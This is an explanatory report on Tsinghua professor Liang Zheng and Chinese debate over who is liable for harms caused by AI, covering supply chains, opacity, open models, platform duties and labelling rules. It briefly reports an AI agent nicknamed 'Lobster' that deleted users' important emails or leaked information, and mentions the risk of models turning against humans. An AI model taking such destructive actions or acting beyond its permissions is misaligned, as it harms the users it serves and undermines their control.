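# Liang Zheng on liability and accountability for harms caused by AI

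## Who Liang Zheng is and what the liability debate is about

Liang Zheng (梁正) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and vice dean of its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). He speaks and writes on how China and other countries should regulate artificial intelligence, including who should be liable for the harm it causes. When an AI system misreads a scan, generates a false criminal record for a real person or drives into a cyclist, someone has to decide which of the companies and people behind the system are responsible and what the injured person has to prove. China has no general AI law that settles these questions. Courts, ministries and legal scholars are working out answers piece by piece, and Liang has joined the discussion mostly from a regulator's perspective.

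### An economist in a school of public policy

Liang trained as an economist. According to an older Tsinghua University staff profile, *Liang Zheng*, he entered the economics department of Nankai University in 1993, received a doctorate there in 2003 and taught in Nankai's International Business School. He came to Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management as a postdoctoral researcher and began teaching there in 2006. I-AIIG's current biography, *LIANG Zheng*, lists his research fields as science, technology and innovation policy, the globalisation of research, intellectual property and standardisation, and the governance of emerging technology. He is also deputy director of Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy. He spent a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a Fulbright scholar, and from 2015 to 2018 he sat on an expert group for the China-US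 innovation dialogue.

That list does not include private law, the branch that governs compensation between one party and another, and its absence is reflected in the questions Liang takes up. While a private lawyer starts with an injured person and looks for a defendant, Liang starts with a technology that moves faster than its regulator and looks for instruments that let the regulator keep up.

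Two Chinese legal scholars have directly addressed responsibility for AI, while Liang has made no comparable statement under his own name. In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026), Sun Xiaoxia argues that the law ties responsibility to understanding, judgement and control. An AI system that performs well may still lack all three, so Sun thinks responsibility should in most cases rest mainly with developers, deployers or users. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences discusses the subject in a Legal Daily interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Zhi's tasks for the next three to five years include sorting out the responsibilities of developers, providers and users, and improving remedies for people whose rights an AI system infringes.

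### What Liang has written and said

The fullest text with Liang's name on it is Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024), *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), published in the Chinese journal *E-Government*. It covers the respective roles of hard law, meaning rules that the state can enforce, and soft law, meaning standards, codes, guidelines and pledges that it does not. Liang is the second author, after Zeng Xiong of the University of Science and Technology Beijing, and Zhang Hui of the University of Science and Technology of China is the corresponding author. The views in the article therefore belong to all three, and an outsider cannot tell which sentences are Liang's. The same three published two articles in the journal in 2022, one on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and one on the regulation of algorithms in Europe and the United States. The journal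 received the manuscript of the 2024 article in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Liability comes up in that article only in passing, mainly where the three describe responsibility as scattered among many parties.

Liang's solo statements are shorter and more general. In March 2024 he gave an interview to the state broadcaster CGTN, which Guo (2024) wrote up in *Tech Talk*. *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025), an opinion article printed in *China Daily* on February 6, 2025, discusses international cooperation and what Liang sees as the West's "exclusive circles". In September 2025 the same newspaper ran excerpts from an interview, *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (Liang, 2025), in which he praised a Chinese diplomatic initiative and called responsible AI governance "both a national and global imperative". He did not say there what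 makes governance responsible or who pays when it fails.

The material from 2026 is sparse. GMT8 Press' *Tsinghua University's Liang Zheng* (2026), a one-sentence news flash, reports that Liang recommends moderate subsidies to help businesses adopt AI. On April 17 he gave a keynote at an online conference that I-AIIG held with a Barcelona institute. I-AIIG's summary, *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026), covers data security, the regulation of algorithms, ethical standards and the need for stronger governance of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, but contains nothing on liability. I-AIIG also publishes a good deal that Liang did not write, so its publications don't necessarily reflect his views.

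### Liability and accountability

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Accountability is a wider duty to explain one's conduct, submit to checks and face consequences, whether or not anyone is owed money.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans, and the system misses a tumour. If the patient's treatment starts months late, the patient may sue, and a court will decide whether the hospital or its supplier is liable, meaning that it must pay. If a radiologist catches the error the same afternoon, the patient has lost nothing and has no claim. The hospital is still accountable for the error, so it must answer if the health authority asks how it tested the system, who checks the readings and whether the same thing has happened before.

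Penalties are part of liability, even though they don't compensate victims. For example, a draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law went to the national legislature in August 2026. The People's Daily reporters Zhang Cong and Peng Bo (2026) write in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* that the draft would make the manufacturer or importer of a self-driving car responsible for the car's traffic violations. A company could then face a penalty if its car ran a red light on an empty street. Whether the company must also compensate a pedestrian whom the car hits is a separate question.

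The distinction is easy to lose in translation. The Chinese word *zeren* (责任) can mean responsibility, obligation or liability, while *wenze* (问责) means calling somebody to account. Zeng and colleagues use both words. Translating every *zeren* as "liability" will make a general appeal for responsible conduct sound like a proposal about damages.

### Who the parties are

A developer builds or trains an AI model. A service provider offers an AI service to others, using its own model or someone else's. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses an AI system in its own operations. A user is whoever uses the system. In the example of the missed tumour, one company may have trained the model, a second may have turned it into a scan-reading service, the hospital deployed it and the radiologist used it. One firm can have several of these roles at once, for example by training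 a model and running a public chatbot on it.

Developers and deployers of AI each have a reason to shift responsibility for harm to the other. Norhashim (2026), in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, the record of a discussion held by the national programme AI Singapore, notes that developers may seek to limit their liability for how others use a model and to protect their intellectual property, while deployers want to innovate and open new markets with as little responsibility as possible.

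That Singapore discussion focused on developers and deployers. Chinese drafts of an AI law instead distinguish developers, providers and users, and "user" covers organisations as well as individuals. Zhang and Yang use these three roles in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a scholars' draft that circulated in 2024. Deployers have no separate category. A hospital that offers patients a symptom checker on its website looks like a provider, but when its radiologists use a purchased tool internally, it looks more like a user. Its duties could therefore change even if the institution, and perhaps even the model, stayed the same. Not all Chinese scholars follow the drafts. Zhi uses the same three roles, but Sun lists deployers instead of providers, which could affect how the hospital is classified.

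### Four ways to decide who pays

Under fault liability, the injured person must normally prove that the defendant failed to take proper care. The patient would have to show, for instance, that the hospital never tested the scan reader on people of the patient's age and that a careful hospital would have.

Presumed fault reverses the burden of proof. The defendant is liable unless it proves it was not at fault, so the hospital would have to produce its test records and show that they were good enough.

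Under no-fault liability, also called strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm its activity caused even if it did everything a careful organisation would do. The dispute is then about whether its activity caused the harm.

Product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product. It focuses on the product's condition rather than the maker's conduct, so the patient would try to show that the scan reader was defective and that the defect led to the delay. This assumes that the AI system is legally a product, which is easier to accept for the software in a car than for a chatbot's answer.

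The choice among these rules matters most when nobody can find out what went wrong, which may happen often with AI. Liang called the internal causal mechanism of large models a "black box" in Guo's interview. If the cause stays unknown, a patient who must prove fault will probably lose, and a hospital that must disprove fault may lose. Product liability helps the patient less than it first appears to, because a defect inside an opaque model can be as hard to prove as carelessness.

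### Liang on red lines

Liang told Guo that people take the regulation of AI to mean restriction, but that the industry's development carries greater risk without a "red line". He acknowledged companies' complaints that they were already not moving fast and that norms would slow them further. He replied that regulations or standards "are not restricting the development but helping the industry develop better".

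Liang gave no figures for this claim and named no company that a clear rule had protected. The claim is still plausible when applied to liability, though he did not make the following argument in the interview. A firm that knows what care a court will expect can pay for that care, insure against the remaining risk and set its prices accordingly. Without that knowledge, it must either risk liability it cannot predict or hold back. This argument applies only to clear rules, because a vague duty to behave responsibly adds costs without reducing uncertainty.

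The red lines Liang had in mind seem to be limits that apply before any harm occurs, whereas liability applies afterward. He compared the problem of AI that might act against human beings to telling a monkey what is good for it. Communication fails, he said, so "you can only put it in the zoo" or impose restrictions by compulsion. A country can have strict limits and poor compensation, or the reverse, so supporting red lines does not commit Liang to any rule on compensation.

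He has kept this general position since. In the February 2025 article he warned that AI could outpace regulation, with catastrophic consequences, unless frameworks were prepared in advance. He also presented, with approval, the official Chinese view that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. Tsinghua's repost, *梁正:中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), adds a Chinese summary describing China's domestic approach as a combination of legal frameworks, technical standards and ethical guidelines. In the April 2026 keynote, according to I-AIIG, he called for "a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention".

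Legal scholars are less sure that more regulation is good for the industry at this stage. Sun objects to legislation driven by "risk anxiety" and thinks that heavy rules on immature systems can stifle innovation. Zhi wants lawmakers to put encouraging innovation first and leave companies room for trial and error. Their views are closer to Liang's than they sound, because neither opposes firm rules in principle. Sun supports strict liability and real-time monitoring where lives are at stake, as in medicine and driving.

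### No general AI law yet

As of November 4, 2026, China had no unified national AI law, according to the latest report on the subject, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive one, Caixin reported, but passage by early December would have been very quick. The legislature's 2026 plan, quoted in Legal Daily, only requires the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting, with review to be arranged as circumstances allow. The government had not published an official draft as of mid-2026, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the law-firm guide Legal 500.

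Scholars have published their own drafts, including the one by Zhang and Yang's group and a model law by a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences team, neither of which has legal force. The model law is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

China does have general statutes, with narrower rules on top. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Legal 500 says the article sets no detailed compliance duties. Ministries have issued separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services, the labelling of AI content, ethics review and, since July 2026, AI companions. Zhi defends this approach of legislating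 field by field first, learning from the courts, and writing the general law once the technology and its uses are better understood. For now, a person harmed by an AI system has to rely mainly on ordinary tort law, which, as Legal 500 notes, Chinese judges have generally applied to AI without inventing new doctrines.

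## Why responsibility is hard to assign along the AI supply chain

Someone suing over harm from an AI system has to decide which party to name as defendant, and a regulator has to know whom to ask for an explanation. Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024) argue that large models make the regulator's job much harder because many parties adapt the same model, its uses keep changing, its workings are opaque, and open release spreads it beyond its maker's control. They conclude that the traditional system of *zhuti zeren* (主体责任), in which the law names a party and assigns it duties, cannot cover everyone who takes part in large-model technology, which leaves gaps in regulation.

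The argument takes up less than two pages and concerns regulatory accountability, not compensation. A gap in one doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the other. For example, a Chinese regulator may have no power over a foreign company that retrained a model, but a patient in Beijing can still sue the hospital that used it.

The three give no worked case, so this one is invented. A developer publishes a general-purpose model that anyone can download. A software firm trains it further on drug guidelines and sells the result to hospitals as a dosage adviser. A hospital installs it, and a doctor there asks for the dose of a blood thinner for an elderly patient with weak kidneys. The system recommends the full adult dose, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient has a serious bleed.

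### Many parties adapt the model

Large models have a long supply chain that reaches into many industries. Zeng and colleagues write that everyone along it takes part in "tuning" the model to some degree, while data moves between countries with different rules, so the responsible parties are numerous and scattered. Even the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training share some of the responsibility, because the finished model largely reflects their preferences and may pick up their biases.

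The hospital case has four main parties:

| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open model | How it trained the model and how the model performed in general tests, but not that this hospital would use it | Test medical questions before release, publish the weak spots, warn against unsupervised clinical use |
| Software firm | That doctors would rely on the doses, and which guidelines it had added | Test cases of kidney disease, make the system ask for kidney results, block doses above a set limit |
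| Hospital | Its patients, its staff's workload and its own record of drug errors | Run a trial first, require a pharmacist's check |
| Doctor | This patient's kidney results | Look the dose up in a standard reference |

These parties are not hard to find, and any of them might have prevented the bleed. Responsibility becomes hard to assign when each party reasonably relies on another. The firm may assume that a pharmacist checks every dose, while the hospital assumes that the firm tested for kidney disease. The number of parties cannot be the whole problem, since a car also has dozens of suppliers.

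Participants in the Singapore roundtable that Norhashim recorded compared AI with older products, asking whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. A component maker does much of the part's design and may be the only one who knows its flaws, which is a reason to hold it more liable. By that test, the open model in the hospital case looks closer to a raw material and the dosage adviser closer to a component. Participants also thought that responsibility should shift toward deployers as they add their own training data. They worried that some users feel so remote from the controls that they trust the system too much, as the doctor may have done.

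### Rules cannot list every use

The risks of a generative model change whenever someone gives it new data, puts it to a new use or connects it to another system. Zeng and colleagues argue that existing rules cannot list all these situations, and that judging risk by the specific setting no longer works once one model handles many tasks and several kinds of input. They think even the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk, may fail for this reason.

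This describes the developer's position well, because the developer could not have listed every ward where someone might use its model. The software firm's position is different because it sold only dosage advice. Uncertainty about use shrinks as a model moves down the chain, but it can grow again at the end. For example, nurses might start asking about doses for children when the firm had tested the system only for adults.

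Courts have long dealt with unforeseen situations by applying general standards. On September 7, 2026, China's top court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, the first such document from a national supreme court, according to the Supreme People's Court's release. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"), explains that judges are to decide what care developers, providers and users owed by weighing the setting, the system's autonomy, the transparency of the technology and information, the potential risk and whether prevention was technically possible. A judge can apply those factors to a ward that no legislator had in mind, but only after the bleed has happened. Zeng and colleagues are worried about a regulator who has to act before then.

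### The black box

Zeng and colleagues use ChatGPT to illustrate the problem of tracing AI decisions. How ChatGPT produces answers is not transparent, which complicates both tracing a decision back through the system and holding someone responsible when the system spreads false information.

Even if nobody in the hospital case can explain why the system recommended a full dose, an investigator can learn a lot by testing it from outside. An engineer could put the doctor's question to the original model and to the firm's version a few hundred times each. If only the firm's version recommends the full dose, the extra training probably introduced the error. If both do, the error was probably there from the start and the firm failed to catch it. Open release makes this comparison easier because anyone can obtain the original, but the test works only if the firm kept the exact version the hospital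 was using that day.

The top court's guidance also addresses opacity, but only for copyright. A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model operates. Liu Yan (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, quotes the presiding judge Li Jian as explaining that AI is complex and opaque, and that outsiders cannot get the evidence. A similar rule would help the bleeding patient, but a court would first have to extend it to physical injury.

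False information, the article's own example, has become somewhat easier to trace since 2024. Rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label on AI-generated content and another in the file's metadata. Zhong Yiming (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* ("How can legislation solve the problems of AI governance?"), reports that in one cross-border fake-news case the labels helped a university team trace the source in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. This is only one case. Labels also identify only the tool and the people who spread the content, so they would add little in the hospital example, where the hospital already knows which tool it used.

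Liang's own "black box" remark, in the March 2024 interview with CGTN, was about a different danger, the "uncontrollable risk" of a model turning against human beings through abilities that science cannot yet explain. Liang did not make the connection himself, but the compulsory restrictions he favoured there could make fault easier to prove. If a rule barred dosage systems from exceeding a standard maximum without a pharmacist's approval, an investigator could show that someone had broken the rule without having to explain how the model works.

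He returned to the problem in an interview with Wang Meihua, *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how does governance keep up?"), published in the People's Daily Overseas Edition in July 2026. He named two responses to dangers that come from the technology itself, which were basic research to make AI explainable and, for the time being, red lines. He compared large models to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which he said flew decades before theory could explain why. If the comparison holds, rules on responsibility will have to work for a long time without an explanation of how the models work.

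### Open release

A developer cannot take back a model after releasing it openly. Zeng and colleagues count 15 open models among about 45 with more than ten billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. That is about a third, so they exaggerate when they call open release the mainstream way of developing large models. This barely weakens the argument, since one good open model is enough for thousands of adaptations.

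Their main concern here is crime. People can use open models to write phishing emails or malicious code, and they mention dark-web users who train models on harmful data. These cases support the claim of a gap much better than the hospital example does. If a fraudster downloads a model, removes its safeguards and disappears, the victim has nobody to sue except the developer, who knew of neither the fraudster nor the victim.

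In the hospital case every party is known, but the developer's options are still limited after release. If the developer discovers the dosage error a month later, it can correct its own copy and publish a warning, but it cannot repair the copy inside the firm's product.

Chinese courts now have grounds to be lenient because of this lack of control. According to the People's Court Daily's summary, *以人为本智能向善* (2026), someone who supplies code modules free under an open-source licence, and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks, may escape liability. Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for Studies on AI and Law, said in a CCTV News interview, *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that this is because the supplier charges nothing and cannot control what others later build. But the provision is in the guidance's section on intellectual property disputes, so it is doubtful whether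 it would protect the developer against a claim by an injured patient. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt"), thinks the limits of exemption for open and closed models still need work.

### Can responsibility follow control?

Even when a model has many makers, responsibility can be clear if each of them answers for the choices it controlled. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source project Drupal, develops this objection. The developer controls training, testing and release. The company that builds a product controls which data and tools the system can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what is recorded. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the system. Several parties may be responsible for the same harm because each had a different chance to prevent it. The essayist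 favours open models, but the principle applies equally to closed ones.

Zeng Lin, a Chinese lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, would similarly ask who controls the technology, who profits from it and who can foresee the harm. In the hospital case, all three questions point strongly to the software firm, which chose the extra training, sold the product and knew that doctors would act on its numbers. They point less strongly to the developer, which gave its model away and may never have heard of the firm.

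On this view, the hospital also has duties. In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* ("Normative sources of the duty of care of generative AI users"), Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue that users exercise control through the instructions they enter, the settings they adjust and the situations in which they choose to use the system. They say ordinary users should normally check the results. Professional users whose activity creates high risks should also manage those risks, control the quality of the data they enter and keep the system up to date. A hospital that never connected the dosage adviser to its laboratory results would struggle to meet that standard.

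The patient also doesn't have to work out alone who in the supply chain is responsible. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) ("Identifying the responsible parties and designing liability for AI applications") proposes "one-stop" relief for injured people and opposes making developers the first to be held liable. The party that pays could then recover money from the others. Banks already work in a similar way. Participants at Norhashim's roundtable noted that banks are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems, and therefore negotiate specific terms with developers. Shen explained that in accidents involving driver assistance, China's Civil Code makes each party pay according to its responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine.

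Zeng and colleagues did not address the objection in these terms, but they could still reply that somebody has to turn the principle "responsibility follows control" into duties for the developer, the firm, the hospital and the doctor. They complain that the existing system has not done so for everyone involved. Control is also harder to locate than the principle assumes. The software firm controlled its own training but inherited all the developer's earlier work, much of which it could not inspect. And dri.es concedes that release is effectively irreversible, and that open models make it harder to say who is responsible when harm occurs.

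The objection still covers most of the hospital case. The remaining gap is narrower than the article suggests. It consists of cases where the adapters are anonymous or out of reach, and cases where harm occurs even though every party took reasonable care. Liability in the second kind of case depends on the choice between fault and no-fault rules, which the article does not discuss.

### How Liang divided responsibility in 2026

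The 2024 article identifies the gap but doesn't specify how much responsibility each party should bear. It mostly proposes better soft law with firmer legal backing. Liang went further in the July 2026 interview, his most direct statement on the question under his own name.

Liang called the division of powers and responsibility the most pressing problem raised by AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. He mentioned an agent nicknamed "Lobster" that became very popular in China in early 2026 and then deleted some people's important emails or leaked information. He said an agent cannot bear responsibility for such harms, and a user who sets its permissions carelessly may have caused them. Governing agents is therefore essentially a matter of making responsibility clear and controlling permissions. He thought the risks might be manageable in an office but hard to accept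 in driving, financial trading or medical diagnosis.

Liang said that users bear *zhuti zeren*, the term for a named party's main responsibility that the 2024 article had found inadequate. But he insisted that they do not bear it alone, and that designers, developers and providers must also accept "product responsibility" (产品责任). This is the Chinese legal term for product liability, so he may have meant liability for defects, but he cited no statute and did not say what would count as a defect.

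Companies must also inform users properly. Liang criticised carmakers whose advertising suggests that drivers can take their hands off the wheel, even though the system only assists them. After an accident, he said, these companies blame the customer for not reading the manual. A hospital could make the same complaint about a firm that advertised its product as a dosage expert but put the warning about kidney disease on page 60 of the manual.

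Liang divides responsibility according to the machine's autonomy. With driver assistance, the person must stay in control. At Level 4, where the car normally drives itself and people generally cannot intervene, he holds the system and the vehicle mainly responsible. Given what he said about agents, the car itself cannot be responsible, so a company must bear that responsibility. He expects surgical robots to develop in the same way. He wants designers to divide responsibility by level and by situation, and to build that division into the product.

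This is close to the control principle. If the dosage adviser only makes suggestions, Liang's scheme places the main responsibility on the user's side, while the companies behind the adviser bear product responsibility. If the system set the infusion pump itself and staff could not easily override it, more of the responsibility would shift to those companies. He also said in the interview that existing law can already handle many harms from the use of AI, because injuring someone is unlawful whatever the tool. This view is more confident than the one he signed in 2024, when the three stressed the failures of traditional regulation.

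Liang did not give deployers a separate share of responsibility, so the hospital and its doctor both fall under "user", although the hospital chose the system and the doctor may have had no say in the choice. He also did not divide product responsibility between the developer of an open model and the firm that adapts it. China's current five-year plan, which the Supreme People's Court quotes, calls for "exploring" rules on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users.

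## Platform duties and accountability mechanisms

Chinese regulation is more detailed for service providers that offer generative AI to the public than for any other party in the supply chain. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The Measures are legally binding and took effect that August.

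Article 9 gives a provider the responsibilities of a content producer, so a chatbot company can no longer claim to the regulator that it only carries what its model writes. Earlier Chinese rules made whoever produced infringing content directly liable for it, while a service that carried the content was liable only if it knew or should have known about the infringement.

A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, halt its spread, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report it to the authorities. It must act against users who break the law with its service, and it must run a channel for public complaints. If its service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, it must also file details of its algorithms with the CAC and carry out a security assessment.

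If a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher has a criminal record, the teacher can complain to the provider and the authorities, and may get the answer corrected. But the Measures contain no rules on damages or on who must prove what, so a teacher who lost a job over the answer would have to seek compensation under ordinary tort law. The Measures' own sanctions are mainly warnings, public criticism and orders to correct violations.

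### From true answers to reasonable effort

The April 2023 draft was stricter. According to Sixth Tone's *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*, it required a security review before a generative product reached the public and required all content to be "true and accurate". No company can guarantee that for a model that predicts likely text. The final version requires steps to make output more accurate and reliable, and it limits the security assessment to the influential services just described. The regulators also dropped a duty to fine-tune a model within three months of discovering unlawful content and exempted research and internal business use.

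Under the draft, the false statement about the teacher would have been a breach in itself. Under the final text, the provider can reply that it made a reasonable effort, so the regulator cannot rely on one bad answer and has to examine how the company works. The narrower scope also leaves out some dangerous uses. The dosage adviser in the hospital example probably falls outside the Measures, since the software firm sells it to hospitals, not to the public.

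Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, read the Measures as a decision to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. They welcome the slowdown because it may ease an international "race to the bottom", though they report that Chinese critics fear heavy burdens on firms and users. However, regulators spent three months removing burdens from the draft, which fits poorly with a decision to slow AI down.

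### Labels and deepfakes

The Interim Measures refer to the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis* (2022) for labelling. Those provisions took effect in January 2023 and cover AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out fuller rules. Four agencies, including the police ministry, issued these measures jointly, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

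*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study from mid-2026, describes each party's duties. The provider embeds a hidden label in every file, with the provider's name or code and a content number, and adds a visible label where the content might mislead the public. App stores check that the apps they carry comply. Platforms where people post content look for the hidden label, a declaration by the user or technical traces of AI, and add a visible label if they find any of these. Users must declare AI content when they post it. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then state the user's duties in an agreement and keep a log for at least six months.

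The study found weak points at every stage. Dreamina, an image and video generator owned by ByteDance, gives paying customers output without watermarks. Taking a screenshot removes the hidden label. Commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. In June 2026 the study's author still found obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle platform also known as Rednote. Platforms also mistakenly label human-made work as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that a human made it.

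Even a perfect label would do little for some victims. In August 2025 the billiards player Wang Sinuo found pornographic videos online that appeared to show her. She denounced them as AI-generated and said she was pursuing legal action, Zhang Xu reported in *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. A visible label on such a video tells viewers that it is fake but leaves most of the humiliation in place. The hidden label could be more useful to her, because it might identify the tool used to make the video. Providers have to share labelling information with the authorities, but the 2026 study mentions no right for a victim to see it.

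Platforms can at least take such material down. China Daily (2025) reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had acted against 11,000 accounts in a campaign against impersonation. Douyin had also removed more than 10,000 videos that faked the face and voice of a person surnamed Wen for marketing. Li Liang, a deputy president of Douyin's parent group, called detection an "industry-wide challenge". Removal stops the harm from growing, but it does not compensate Wen or customers who bought something because they trusted the videos.

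Liang Zheng has said little about deepfakes. Tsinghua's summary of his February 2025 article lists them, along with fraud and autonomous weapons, as major risks. CGTN's write-up of his 2024 interview discusses labelling and portrait rights, but that passage is the broadcaster's own. He does not appear to have said publicly whether a platform, or the company behind the tool, should compensate someone like Wang.

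The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) summarises a paper in which Bao Kham Chau and George He argue that China, the European Union and the United States all fail to hold the makers of generative models accountable for misuse. They would make these companies liable in most cases, partly because they are the "cheapest cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This argument is persuasive for a company that runs its own face-swapping service and can block requests for nudity, but weaker for the maker of an open model, who cannot block anything after release.

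### Platforms as rule-writers

Zeng and colleagues give platforms an important part in regulation. A statute may require providers to label synthetic content, but someone still has to decide where the label goes and what happens to users who leave it off. Zeng and colleagues cite labelling by Zhihu (a question-and-answer site), Douyin and Xiaohongshu, which published their own rules to carry out the Interim Measures and developed tools to apply them. The researchers expected this practice to become an important source for national standards.

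Douyin announced its labelling rules in May 2023, when the deep synthesis rules already applied and the draft Measures were out for comment. The final Measures came two months later. The company also required digital avatars to be registered and said that people who publish AI content would be responsible for the consequences. This shows a risk in letting platforms write working rules, because a platform can use them to shift responsibility to its users. Yu Yang of Tsinghua told Sixth Tone that platforms notice problems sooner than regulators do, and that their measures could help regulators write better rules.

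The prediction about standards held up well. Regulators issued voluntary guidelines on labelling methods in August 2023 and a mandatory national standard in 2025. But the duty to label was hard law throughout. Companies and standards bodies experimented only with how to carry it out, so soft law achieved less than it would have by creating the duty itself.

Zeng and colleagues also claim that China relies mainly on soft law to govern AI. But Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural features of China's AI governance policies and how to improve them"), analysed policy texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that hard law was dominant and soft constraints were weak. Zeng and colleagues are right that China has no dedicated AI statute, but they define hard law as anything a state body issues and enforces, and the Interim Measures meet that definition.

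### What voluntary ethics lacked

They want more soft law, but they harshly criticize what already exists. China's internet industry association had issued dozens of pacts and appeals, they write, yet companies rarely reported that any had been useful. Many merely repeated legal principles and gave staff nothing to apply. The three also found no published review case or transparency report from the ethics committees set up by Tencent, Alibaba and the facial-recognition company Megvii.

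They also cite an Arizona State University survey of 634 soft-law programmes for AI worldwide, about 60% of which did not publicly list any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The figure is not specific to China. Some of these programmes may enforce their rules without publishing how, but an outsider cannot tell which ones do. They give Google's 2019 ethics committee as an example of a programme without real enforcement, because it had no real power to veto projects.

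Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group took a more favorable view of technology companies the same year in a draft paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (2024) ("Global AI governance and China's approach"). They write that these companies generally have internal ethics committees, which regularly publish their practice and thinking. They also warn against premature regulation and argue that only those who develop and apply AI first-hand can directly perceive its risks. Two Alibaba employees and two institute staff wrote the paper. Liang is listed only as one of two reviewers, so its views should not be attributed to him.

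The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of evidence. The paper's evidence is a set of principles, governance tools and an Alibaba white paper, which describe how a company says it makes decisions. Zeng and colleagues looked for actual decisions, such as a product that a committee delayed or rejected. Alibaba, which the paper describes as a developer, provider and deployer of large models, also has an obvious interest in self-regulation.

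### The proposed remedies

The least demanding remedy in the 2024 article is to open up companies' ethics committees. A company would set up a committee, apply its ethics code in daily business, and publish the committee's cases and an annual transparency report for the public to check. A published case could help an injured person, for instance by showing that the maker of a face-swapping tool had discussed pornographic misuse and launched the product unchanged. That gives companies a reason to leave such cases out, and readers cannot compare the report with the company's files. The three also wanted the government to bring its ethics-review rules into force quickly, so that companies could not use principles as an "amulet" against regulators.

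A supplier's declaration of conformity is a written statement to another company that the supplier's system meets the requirements of a code or standard on matters such as intended use, performance and safety. The supplier assesses its own system, so any further checking is left to the customer. In the hospital example, the software firm might declare that its adviser was suitable for patients with kidney disease. If that was false, the hospital could use the statement against the firm, and the patient's lawyer could ask for it too. If the firm had declared the system unsuitable for such patients, the document would instead suggest that the hospital was responsible.

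In audit and certification, a company opens its system to an outside auditor, who tests it against published criteria and grants or refuses a mark. Zeng and colleagues point to a programme of the engineering association IEEE with separate marks for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias. An independent test record is better evidence for an injured person than a company's word, but a mark can also help the company argue that it took proper care. Zeng and colleagues do not discuss who would pay or supervise the auditors.

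In their brief section on penalties, they suggest damage to reputation as one sanction but don't say who would impose it. A trade association could name an offending member or expel it. Elsewhere in the article they observe that most soft law sets no sanctions, and that in the minority that does, the most severe is loss of membership. The members checking compliance would often be competitors of the company they were checking. An injured person might get public confirmation that the company behaved badly, which would have some value to a victim whom nobody believed. A well-known brand has reason to fear damage to its reputation, but the anonymous operator of a deepfake tool has almost no reason to.

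They propose rewarding companies that follow the rules with lighter penalties or none. The company would have to show its record of compliance, and the regulator would decide how much credit it deserved. An injured person gains only indirectly, if the prospect of leniency leads companies to prevent more accidents.

The most ambitious remedy is to turn tested soft law into hard law. Companies or associations try out a rule, regulators review how it worked, and legislators or ministries then make it binding. The three cite their 2022 article, *欧美算法治理实践的新发展与我国算法综合治理框架的构建* ("New developments in algorithm governance in Europe and the United States and the construction of a comprehensive Chinese framework"), which observed that the European Commission took a similar path, beginning with policy proposals and ethics guidelines and following them with laws that carry penalties. The EU published its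 guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019 and proposed the AI Act two years later.

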